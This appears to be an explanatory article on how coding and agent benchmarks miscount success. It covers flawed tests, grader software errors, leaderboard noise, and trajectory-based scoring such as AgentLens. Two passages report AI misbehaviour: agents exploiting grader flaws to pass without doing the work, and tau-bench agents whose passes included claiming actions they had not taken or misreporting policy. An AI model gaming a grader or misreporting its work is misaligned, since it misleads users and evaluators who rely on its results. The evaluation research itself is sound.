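In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led the company to withdraw this recommendation in July 2026.

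An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task several times by running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher then made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task.

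| Share of all 731 tasks | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken for any reason | 27.4% (200 tasks) | 34.1% (249 tasks) |
| Tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Only the flaw in the bottom row lets incomplete solutions pass. The other main flaws, which were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, tend to make correct solutions fail. A flawed benchmark can therefore understate an agent's ability as easily as overstate it.

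The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers reported more than twice as often. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. The audit may have missed some lenient tests because they produce passes, which attract less suspicion than strange failures.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected flaws. To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer solved the task from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or the human solution. The team kept the change only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

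This blind check shows that a right solution can pass, but not that wrong ones fail. The team confirmed that an empty patch fails every task, but most wrong solutions are better than one. It discarded 33 tasks because their tests were insufficient and its engineers did not write new ones. The tests for one of these tasks covered only the error handling of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

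### What project maintainers would accept

In a *Research Update* from August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with human judgement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its runs passed the tests. METR's reviewers examined 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and considered none ready to merge. One of the four passing patches had a fault in its core function and was clearly a false pass. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a passing patch needed 26 more minutes of human work on average.

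In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test pass rates. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

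Not all of these are false passes. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style. An inelegant patch that works is a right solution for a user who needs a quick repair, but it may not be for someone who has to maintain the code for years. The agents also had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

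The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. That sample was small, though, and a maintainer may turn down a working patch for its style. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that overly strict tests are more common than this review found.

### Passing by doing nothing

Many benchmarks for other kinds of agents compare the final state of a database or website with the expected state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular agent benchmarks with a checklist and found flaws in how seven of them judge success.

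τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark for which Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In terms of the formula, an agent that does nothing has s = 0, so its whole score is f. Running one is a cheap way to find the most lenient tasks in a benchmark.

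KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips, tests each program on random numbers and compares the results with those of a correct program. But its grader always used the same data shapes and memory layouts, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. The checklist therefore includes checks that test inputs cover all relevant variations and that the expected state is too complex for an agent to reach by accident.

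Agents sometimes also exploit a grader's flaws to pass without doing the intended work. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that this rarely succeeded on most of its benchmarks.

### Errors in the grading software

The software that applies the rules for success can fail even when the rules are sound. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recalculated results from two public leaderboards using their published records. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models in the same scaffolds. On 41 of the airline tasks from τ-bench, HAL's general-purpose scaffold scored 30%, 13 points lower than a scaffold written for the benchmark.

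The general scaffold often ended its conversations in a way that did not trigger grading, so the grader judged only 51% of its runs and HAL stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded runs under the same rule, the scaffold's score rose to 43% and the gap closed. The missing grades had the same effect as a low t, because correct solutions counted as failures.

The corrected score also includes false passes. Most of the increase came from tasks where the agent only had to look something up, and on those tasks the rule accepts any run that leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change to the database, the score rose from 28% to 33%. Every additional pass there contained the required change, so HAL had recorded these solved tasks as failures.

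Liu found two more errors at HAL that matter to anyone who looks beyond the pass rate. The published cost was double the real one in 70 of 134 runs, and 68% of the airline records listed the grader's actions as if the agent had taken them. In 58 cases the agent had used no tools, yet its record showed the complete correct sequence of actions. HAL's maintainers confirmed all three errors and added warnings to the leaderboard, but left the archived records unchanged.

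The other leaderboard, for the newer τ²-bench, shows how a change in the grader can look like a change in the agent. After the success criteria for 14 airline tasks were updated, regrading 800 stored runs changed 77 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points. In another part of the benchmark, the regrading program misread the format of four files and reported no error, and the scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points.

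Suppose a company compares an old version's stored score with a new version's score from an updated grader. The grader update alone could shift the score by a few points, creating a false difference or canceling out a real regression. Liu recommends publishing every score with the grader's version and the fraction of runs it graded. An evaluator should grade both versions with the same version of the grader.

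### When test errors exceed the gaps between agents

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) uses the SWE-ABS verdicts to examine the top 30 entries on SWE-bench's official leaderboard. The stronger tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passes. This share ranges from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, and typically varies by about 2 points after allowing for sampling error. Rejecting the same share for every agent would leave the ranking unchanged, but this variation can reorder neighbours on the leaderboard, which are usually only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

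Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents whose scores differed. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The reversal between the top two agents in the SWE-ABS study is also too small to show which was better. Stronger tests did help separate the leading group from the rest, cutting the number of agents statistically tied for first from 23 to five.

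Dong and colleagues also recommend graded credit instead of pass or fail for tasks with a measurable result. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The grader measures the running time, checks it against a limit and discards it. On another task, three models passed on every run, but one typically achieved a 10.9-fold speedup and the other two only 1.3-fold, about the same as the benchmark's reference solution. A company could replace the first model with either of the others and see no change in the pass rate on that task.

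Their score for a quantity J, such as speed, is

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base),

where J_base is a baseline and J_ref a good human solution. Matching the human scores 1. If the human doubled the program's speed, making it four times as fast scores 2 and eight times scores 3, which is the maximum. Results below the baseline score 0. The logarithm and the maximum keep a few spectacular results from dominating the average.

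On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the ten best models tie if they only have to match the median human, but graded credit separates them into three groups. Requiring a result as good as the contest winner's was less effective, because 89% of the earlier models then failed every task.

Graded credit suits only some tasks. The researchers found a quantity they could grade in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and in none of the 30 they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, since a bug fix usually either works or doesn't. Graded credit also requires good tests. A program that is fast because it skips part of the work could get the highest score unless a separate check rejects it first.

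### Looking for false passes after an upgrade

An evaluator who has kept the patches from both versions can retest them without rerunning either agent. The simplest step is to run the project's full test suite. Wang and colleagues found that 7.8% of the passing patches they examined failed it. The evaluator has to exclude tests that fail intermittently or that also fail on the human fix.

New tests catch more mistakes but can make a benchmark too strict. For 53 of the 500 tasks, SWE-ABS generated tests that required details specific to the human fix, and the researchers had to correct them by hand. Excluding those tasks lowers the rejected share of passes from 19.8% to 15.2%. New tests are therefore worth trying on several different solutions that people agree are correct, as well as on wrong ones.

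Differential testing doesn't require anyone to specify the right result in advance, so an evaluator can also use it to compare the two versions' patches with each other. This helps because hidden regressions are usually among the tasks that both versions passed. If two patches behave alike on a wide range of inputs, they are probably both right or both wrong, and the pair matters little for the comparison. Pairs that behave differently are worth inspecting, although a person may still be unable to tell which patch is right, as in the 51 undecided cases.

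The most direct method is to have people review a random sample of passes from each version. If t is 1, the true success rate is the pass rate multiplied by the share of passes that the reviewers confirm. In the invented upgrade, 4.1% of the old version's passes and 12.3% of the new version's are false. Reviewers who checked 100 passes from each would find about 4 and 12 false ones on average. Fisher's test gives p = 0.07 for that difference, so the sample is slightly too small to establish it at the usual 0.05 threshold. With 200 from each, the expected numbers are about 8 and 25, and p is below 0.01.

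The reviewers should not know which version wrote a patch, and they need to agree beforehand whether poor style counts as a failure. Also reviewing some failed runs gives an estimate of t. Human review is slow and depends heavily on the reviewer, as shown by the maintainers who rejected a third of the patches already merged into their own projects. The trajectory can provide further evidence, and AgentLens has a category for passing runs with incomplete implementations.

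## How AgentLens identifies lucky passes

Better tests can expose a wrong patch, but you need the trajectory to tell whether an agent reached a right one by careful work or by guessing. Sahoo and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Illinois built AgentLens to score trajectories automatically. They published the paper in May 2026 and later revised it. AgentLens compares each run with other runs that passed the same task and labels a passing run "Lucky" if its score falls below a cutoff.

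The data are 2,614 runs of OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, with eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. 1,389 runs passed, 1,217 failed and 8 had no recorded result. The method needs at least two passing runs of a task, and 47 tasks had them. That left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed. The models range from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. All eight now have newer successors, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for judging current agents.

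### Labelling each step

AgentLens first splits a run into steps, each consisting of a tool call and the environment's reply. Every step gets one of four labels:

- Exploration: searching, listing directories and reading files.
- Implementation: editing or creating source files.
- Verification: running tests, checking for errors and rereading edited files.
- Orchestration: bookkeeping and steps in which the model only reasons.

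AgentLens assigns the labels using fixed rules, without a language model. The same command can serve different purposes, so the rules take into account what the agent has already done. Reading a test file can be exploration before the first edit and verification afterwards. A search with `grep` always counts as exploration, and running `pytest` counts as verification. Labelling terminal commands by tool alone would put 70–80% of the reference steps in a single category.

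To check the rules, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps. They reached a consensus on 192, and the rules matched it 93.8% of the time. The rules labelled 63 of the 192 steps as verification, compared with 55 in the consensus, which suggests that they overstate how much an agent checks its work. This conflicts with Sahoo and colleagues' claim that the rules lean towards exploration in doubtful cases, which would avoid such overstatement. The sample also contained only 8 implementation steps, too few to test that label properly.

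### Merging passing runs into a reference

A single passing run is a poor reference for scoring other runs, because there is often more than one good way to fix a bug. AgentLens instead merges five passing runs of a task into a "prefix tree acceptor", a branching diagram of known solutions. Runs that begin with the same steps share a path, which splits where they diverge. If two agents both search for a function and open its file, but one then edits the function and the other edits the code that calls it, the diagram has two shared steps followed by two branches. AgentLens never includes the run being scored in its own reference.

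AgentLens merges runs by matching equivalent steps. Two steps match if they have identical content or concern the same function or class. Reads and edits also match if their line ranges overlap by at least 30%, and terminal commands match if they are of the same kind and use similar words. A search with `grep` can therefore match one with `rg`, a different search program.

### Four signals and one score

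AgentLens then compares the run with the reference in four ways.

**Structural alignment** measures whether the run followed a known solution in roughly the right order. It combines the share of reference steps the run took in order with the share of the run's own steps that match the reference path. If a run took all 6 reference steps in order and 6 of its own 8 steps match, the shares are 1 and 0.75, and their harmonic mean is 0.86.

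**Set coverage** is the share of reference steps that the run took, in any order. A run that took 12 of 15 reference steps has a coverage of 0.80.

**Coherence** measures whether the agent moved forward through its work. Going from exploration to implementation is a forward move, as is going from implementation to verification or from any stage to orchestration. Going from verification or implementation back to exploration is a backtrack. A blind retry repeats much the same action without new information. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

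coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backtracks) × (1 − blind retries / transitions).

A transition is the change from one step to the next, even when both steps are in the same stage. Suppose a run has 12 transitions, of which 6 move forward, 2 backtrack and 4 stay within a stage. If the run includes 4 blind retries, its coherence is 6/8 × (1 − 4/12), or about 0.5.

**Temporal profile** measures whether the stages came at the expected time. AgentLens cuts the run into three equal parts, calculates the mix of labels in each and compares it with the reference. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical mixes. The signal is 1 minus the average divergence, so divergences of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 give 0.98. (Sahoo and colleagues print 0.92 for this example, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

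With all four signals converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the combined score is

0.20 × alignment + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × coherence + 0.35 × temporal profile.

A run with the good values above and perfect coherence would score about 93. A run with an alignment of 27, a coverage of 20, a coherence of 50 and a temporal profile of 38 would score about 37.

The weights come from a search for the combination that best separated passes from failures in 278 pilot runs on 10 tasks. They reflect what correlated with passing in those runs, which is not necessarily what an engineer would call good practice.

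The coherence formula can score an agent that debugs its work lower than one that never tests it. An agent that explores, edits, tests, reads more code because the test failed, edits again and tests again makes four forward moves and one backtrack, for a coherence of 0.8. An agent that explores, edits and submits without testing gets 1.0. The temporal profile partly corrects for this, because the untested run lacks the verification steps that successful runs usually have near the end.

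### The tiers and their cutoffs

AgentLens sorts runs into tiers using a separate quality score, which includes 10 points for passing. A passing run is Ideal at 70 or above, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Lucky below 47. Of the 1,136 passes, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) Solid and 122 (10.7%) Lucky. Failed runs also get tiers, and about 55% of them scored at least 47. Sahoo and colleagues consider these runs potentially recoverable because the agent followed a reasonable strategy but made a local mistake.

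The Lucky cutoff of 47 is hard to justify. It is practically the same as 46.4, the combined score that best separated passes from failures in the pilot. But the quality score includes 10 points for passing, which the combined score does not, so a passing run is Lucky only if the rest of its quality score is below 37. The pilot's boundary therefore has no special meaning for the quality score, even though both scores run from 0 to 100.

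AgentLens also sorts the runs without any human judgement of whether they were lucky, so the 10.7% is the share of passes that score below a chosen cutoff. Most passes had combined scores between 50 and 75. If the quality scores are spread similarly, raising the cutoff by a few points would add many runs to the Lucky tier.

### Five kinds of Lucky Pass

A second set of rules divides the 122 Lucky Passes into five categories.

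| Category | Runs | Average steps | Average wasted steps | Runs without any verification | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 19 | 34,000 |
| Brute force | 42 | 35.6 | 19.6 | 17 | 857,000 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 12.1 | 1.2 | 18 | 162,000 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 3.2 | 1 | 1,377,000 |
| Different but valid | 15 | 15.5 | 0.7 | 2 | 233,000 |

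AgentLens applies its rules in a fixed order. It first labels a run minimal if it has at most eight steps, no waste and no verification. It then labels a remaining run brute force if it contains blind retries or other repetitive behaviour. Next it separates out long, unfocused runs, and then runs that match too few of the reference's implementation steps. It labels the rest different but valid.

Minimal runs are the cheapest, and their patches passed. If a project automatically runs a full set of tests on every change, a patch the agent didn't test may still be good value. The risk is greater where nothing else would catch a mistake.

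One of the excessive runs fixed a Django bug by adding a single argument to a function call. GPT-4.1 made the edit in its sixth step and ran the relevant tests successfully in its 43rd. It then spent 57 more steps rereading the same directories, and the whole run used 2.62 million tokens. AgentLens missed most of this waste. It counted an average of 3.2 wasted steps over five runs, or 16 in total, so it can't have counted more than 16 of those 57.

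According to Sahoo and colleagues, the incomplete implementations fix only part of the problem and pass because the tests don't cover the rest. If so, these 41 patches, a third of the Lucky tier, are false passes with a faulty result as well as a weak process. But AgentLens labels them incomplete without testing them, because they overlap little with the reference, and a correct fix in an unexpected place would also overlap little. Running stronger tests on the patches would show how many are wrong.

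Sahoo and colleagues list missing verification as a fault in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, or 115 runs. According to the table, only 57 of these had no verification at all. In the other 58, the agent presumably did some verification but skipped checks that the reference runs included. An agent that tested its fix once can therefore have the same recorded fault as one that never tested it.

### Differences between models

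The share of passes classed as Lucky ranged from 0.5% to 23.2%, depending on the model.

| Model | Pass rate (rank) | Average quality of passes (rank) | Lucky Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) | 1 of 196 (0.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) | 2 of 197 (1.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) | 35 of 187 (18.7%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) | 30 of 155 (19.4%) |
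| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) | 26 of 112 (23.2%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) | 17 of 111 (15.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) | 8 of 105 (7.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) | 3 of 73 (4.1%) |

Every model ranks differently by quality than by pass rate. GPT-4o moves the most, from eighth by pass rate to third by quality. To check whether it ranked higher only because it had solved easy tasks, Sahoo and colleagues compared the models on the 22 tasks that all eight had solved at least once. The quality order stayed the same. When they averaged quality over all attempts, including failures, GPT-4o came fourth. A company that needs working patches would still have little use for an agent that fails two thirds of the time, even if its successful attempts are high quality.

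The models also tended toward different kinds of Lucky Pass. Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal passes, GPT-4.1 produced 18 of the 42 brute-force passes and all five excessive ones, and the two Codex models produced 26 of the 41 incomplete ones. A chi-square test gives p < 0.0001 for the association between model and category, but it treats the 122 runs as independent, although ten tasks account for 77 of them. For example, all six Lucky Passes on one scikit-learn task were minimal passes by Opus 4.6, which is weaker evidence than six on different tasks would be.

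Two pairs of models are successive versions, so they show what a trajectory score could add after an upgrade. The pass rate in this set-up fell by about 11 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and Lucky Passes rose from 1 to 35. About one in eleven of the newer model's passes was a short edit that the agent never checked, which could not have been seen from the pass rate. The pass rate fell by 19 points from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex. The Lucky share also fell, from 19.4% to 15.3%, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

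### Five passes on one task

Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the tiers with the task psf_requests-1724. It concerns how Requests, a Python library for sending web requests, converts a request's method name to capitals. Five passing runs received very different scores.

| Model | Tier or category | Quality score | Steps | Coherence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ideal | 88 | 11 | 1.00 | 80% |
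| Claude Opus 4.5 | Solid | 67 | 28 | 0.53 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lucky, minimal | 33 | 4 | 0.50 | 12% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Lucky, incomplete | 32 | 6 | 0.40 | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | Lucky, brute force | 22 | 34 | 0.03 | 16% |

GPT-4o found the relevant line, fixed it, added a test, ran the related tests and reviewed its change. Opus 4.5 also solved the task but explored more than it needed to. Opus 4.6 made a targeted edit and stopped without testing it.

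The last two runs passed even though, according to Sahoo and colleagues, neither edited the library. GPT-5.3-Codex read some files and wrote a script to reproduce the bug. The researchers describe GPT-4.1's run as 34 steps of disordered exploration. These passes are puzzling because SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code, so an unchanged library should not pass.

Either the agents changed the library in a way that AgentLens didn't record or recognise, or the tests passed for a reason unrelated to the patch, such as a difference in the environment. In the first case, the low scores rest on missing data. In the second, the passes are grading errors. Sahoo and colleagues attribute incomplete passes to gaps in the tests, which can let a partial fix through but can't make a failing test pass on unchanged code.

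Running the tests several times on the unmodified library and comparing the submitted patches with the logs would probably settle the question. The answer matters beyond this example because the task accounted for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes, the most of any task.

### When a low score is misleading

The 15 runs in the last category have low scores mainly because they differ from the reference. Without them, the Lucky share falls from 10.7% to 9.4%. In one of these runs, GPT-5.2-Codex worked on a bug in Sphinx, a documentation generator. It found the code, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, fixed the bug and ran two kinds of check. This is close to textbook practice, but the run scored 37 because it matched only 11.3% of the reference steps.

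This category holds the runs left over after the other rules are applied, so not all of them were careful. For example, Opus 4.6 fixed a bug in Pylint, a program that checks Python code, with six steps of exploration and two edits. It took a valid alternative route but never tested the result. Fewer than 15 runs in this category may therefore be unfairly labelled, though the other categories probably contain some too.

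AgentLens may have misclassified a run on Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. GPT-5.2-Codex spent its first four steps searching the wrong directory, then found the right file, wrote a script to reproduce the problem, made a single correct edit and tested edge cases. AgentLens classed this as brute force, with 12 of 18 steps wasted and a coherence of 0.20. The start was clumsy, but the agent wasn't working by trial and error, since it fixed the problem with one edit after reading the code.

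Coverage also penalizes short runs. The Pylint run had eight steps and the reference solution had 21, so even if every step had matched, its coverage would have been only 38%. Minimal runs average 3.2 steps and can seldom cover much of a reference. Some of their low scores are therefore due to their length, whether or not the agent needed more steps.

Most kinds of waste are less common in Lucky runs than in Ideal ones. In the table, "regression loop" means a return to an earlier stage of the work, not a regression in the code or between versions. The step counts are averages over the runs where the pattern occurred.

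| Pattern | Ideal runs affected | Steps wasted | Lucky runs affected | Steps wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression loops | 47.6% | 18.6 | 18.0% | 7.1 |
| Blind retries | 44.5% | 2.7 | 39.3% | 11.4 |
| Redundant steps | 57.2% | 2.9 | 24.6% | 4.3 |
| Cyclic patterns | 41.5% | 3.9 | 15.6% | 3.4 |
| Unnecessary exploration | 6.6% | 2.0 | 0.8% | 1.0 |

Multiplying each share by its step count and adding the results gives about 13.5 wasted steps per Ideal run and 7.4 per Lucky run. Sahoo and colleagues describe Ideal runs as "principled, low-waste, and well-ordered", but these figures do not support "low-waste". The researchers explain that Ideal runs have more room for wasteful patterns because they are long and thorough. Comparing the share of steps wasted would be fairer.

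Blind retries fit the description of a Lucky Pass best, since they take up four times as many steps in Lucky runs as in Ideal ones. But nearly all the waste in the Lucky tier comes from the 42 brute-force runs, while the other 80 wasted about one step each. The brute-force category is therefore a better place to look for agents that stumble onto a solution than the Lucky tier as a whole.

### How well the score separates passes from failures

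If AgentLens measures something useful, successful runs should generally score higher than failed ones. Sahoo and colleagues tested this with the combined score, which gives no points for passing. A randomly chosen pass scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 76.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (an AUROC of 0.766). In the pilot, removing any one signal lowered the AUROC by 0.016 to 0.037, and changing a weight by 0.05 lowered it by at most 0.006.

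A simpler method that compares each run with individual passing runs and keeps the best match did better, with an AUROC of 0.805. Sahoo and colleagues prefer the merged reference because it can show where a run left the known solutions, while the simpler method gives only a similarity score and the closest run. In one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the known solutions split into two branches at the eighth step. AgentLens could report that another agent left both branches at that step by editing a third file. That is a good reason to use the merged reference for diagnosis, but it doesn't make the merged score better at identifying lucky runs.

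The significance tests are unreliable. Sahoo and colleagues report that only the combined score separates passes from failures significantly (p = 0.0017) and that no single signal reaches p < 0.05. With 1,136 passes and 679 failures, however, even the weakest signal's AUROC of 0.653 would be highly significant. The p-values must come from a much smaller sample, and the paper's introduction attributes the 0.0017 to a pilot set.

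The quality score, which determines the tiers, includes a 10-point bonus for passing. Without the bonus, the two most successful models worked about as well, by this measure, when they failed as when they passed. Sonnet 4.5's passes averaged 67.4 with the bonus and 57.4 without it, while its failures averaged 57.7. Opus 4.5's passes averaged 56.2 without the bonus, and its failures averaged 55.5. The difference was larger for weaker models such as GPT-4.1, whose passes averaged 44.7 without the bonus and whose failures averaged 34.6.

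### Lucky passes inside the reference

AgentLens builds its references from runs that passed the tests, so a reference can include Lucky runs. In 30 of the 47 tasks, at least one passing run was Lucky. AgentLens doesn't count behaviour as waste if it occurs in a known solution, so when a reference contains pointless repetition, AgentLens won't count the same repetition as waste in other runs.

In an appendix added to the paper, Sahoo and colleagues measured the effect. They first rebuilt the references from five passing runs per task, leaving out all runs by the model being scored. This lowered the Lucky share from the published 10.7% to 8.3%. When they also left out every Lucky run, the share rose to 9.2%. The ranking of the models stayed the same, and the AUROC fell by 0.006.

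So Lucky runs make the references slightly too lenient, but they matter less than the choice of reference runs in general. The correction is incomplete. Sahoo and colleagues chose which runs to remove using the published quality scores, which they had calculated with references that could contain Lucky runs. A false pass with an orderly trajectory would also have stayed in, because AgentLens can't detect a wrong patch.

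A model also tends to score higher when the references include its own runs. Leaving out those runs lowered the quality scores of seven of the eight models, by up to 3.8 points. Sonnet 4.5 moved from third place to first, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o each dropped one place. The choice of reference runs can therefore account for differences of a few points between models. Moderate changes to the rules for matching steps had almost no effect.

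The number of runs to merge is a rough choice too. In the pilot, merging two runs gave an average AUROC of 0.749, three gave 0.697, four gave 0.670 and five gave 0.777. But with five, AgentLens could score only 31 of the 41 test cases because some references had grown too large. The results also varied widely between cases, so there is little evidence that five is better than two.

### Whether Lucky Passes predict later failures

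A weak process matters mainly because it might fail next time, but Sahoo and colleagues never test whether agents fail more often after Lucky Passes than after other passes.

The AgentLens results provide only indirect evidence. Of the 428 runs with a quality score below 47, 122 passed (29%), while 1,014 of the 1,387 higher-scoring runs passed (73%). Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because passing adds 10 points and the references consist only of passing runs. The comparison between models is no clearer, because the two with the highest pass rates had almost no Lucky Passes, but GPT-4o, which had the lowest pass rate, also had almost none.

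A proper test has to look at agents and tasks rather than single runs, because a repeated run starts from scratch and its chance of passing doesn't depend on which earlier run was labeled Lucky. But an agent whose passes on a task are mostly Lucky could be less likely to pass that task than an agent whose passes are mostly Ideal.

The 1,815 runs average almost five per model and task, which is enough for a first test of whether the Lucky share is related to how often a model passes. An evaluator could use some of the runs to find the Lucky share for each model and task, and the rest to measure the pass rate. Comparing models on the same task would partly separate the effect of a weak process from the task's difficulty. With so few runs in each group, the test would detect only a strong relationship, and a convincing answer would probably need ten or more new runs per model and task.

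Process scores might also help developers choose training examples. Developers often train models on any run that passed, and Sahoo and colleagues suggest removing the Lucky ones, but they did not test this. *From Patches to Trajectories* describes a related approach, which trained on about 1,800 tasks using runs selected for steady progress towards a known solution. This raised pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified by up to 10.8 points and cut the cost of a run by about 15%. It also worked better than training on runs selected only by outcome. The result supports choosing runs by their process, but because the selection method differs from AgentLens, it does not show whether the AgentLens score would choose them well.

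## Other ways to score the path an agent took

AgentLens scores a run by its resemblance to earlier successful runs. Other methods examine more specific features of the trajectory, such as how far the agent got, whether it broke a rule or whether it tested its work.

### Partial credit for milestones

A support agent that verifies a customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Both count as failures in a pass rate, so Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components.

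Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, split many of their tasks into subgoals by hand. Putting a clean egg in the microwave has four: open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. After each action, a program checks which subgoals the agent has met, and

progress rate = highest share of subgoals met at any point in the run.

An agent that has only opened the fridge scores 0.25. The score is the highest value the agent reaches, so it doesn't fall if the agent later undoes its work.

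Four of the researchers rated 60 trajectories for each of eight kinds of task without seeing the automatic scores. For every kind, their ratings correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95. Progress rate and completion rate can rank models differently. CodeLlama-34b made more progress than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but completed fewer tasks (7.6% against 10.0%), partly because it often forgot to issue the final "finish" command. The method is weaker for real work, which often allows several sequences of subgoals, because it assumes there is only one. Ma and colleagues had to edit about 5% of the problems to make that assumption true.

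The benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) avoids this by checking only the final state of the computer, in no fixed order. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of 1.6 hours and have 27 checkpoints on average. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim, which involves finding the right amount among messy receipts and reacting to an email that arrives partway through. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent tested, completed 20.6% of the tasks but had an average partial score of 54.8%.

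Two people completed each task to check that it was solvable and that the checkpoints covered the main work. The developers also looked for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked. For example, a driving route could earn credit if the task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the waypoints. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) uses a similar design for command-line work, with a weighted average of subtask scores.

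Checkpoints on the final state measure how much of the job the agent finished but show little about how it worked. Gains and losses within a single task can also cancel out in the score. Two versions could each meet 26 of 27 checkpoints on the expense claim, even though one left out a minor note and the other never submitted the claim. Evaluations therefore still need to report completed tasks separately.

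### Rules that a run must not break

A rule-based check compares the agent's trajectory with a list of rules and reports which ones the agent broke. It can catch errors that don't show in the final database, such as refunding the right customer without first checking who was asking.

The simplest rules check the names of the tools an agent called. If the expected sequence is "verify identity, process refund, send confirmation", the strict mode of *AgentTrustCI* (2026) fails a run that also looks up the order, while its relaxed mode allows extra calls as long as the three expected ones occur in order. It can also forbid certain tools or repeated calls. But its sequence check compares only tool names, so a run would pass even if the customer failed the identity check and the agent issued the refund anyway. *AgentLTL* (2026) also records each call's arguments and result, without which a rule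 could not require that the identity check succeeded.

Other rules concern what the agent tells the customer, and checking these usually takes a language model. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench. A judge model then answered six yes-or-no questions about every run:

- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
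- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report data correctly?
- Did it respect the user's wishes?
- Did it answer the user's questions?

A success counts only if all six answers are yes. In the formula, U is 1 if the benchmark marks the run as passed, and each I is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no:

gated success = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆.

Cao and colleagues call a pass with at least one "no" a corrupt success.

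| Model and domain | Ordinary pass rate | Gated pass rate | Share of passes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Requiring four clean successes in a row lowers the retail figures to 24% for GPT-5, 4% for Kimi and 3% for Mistral.

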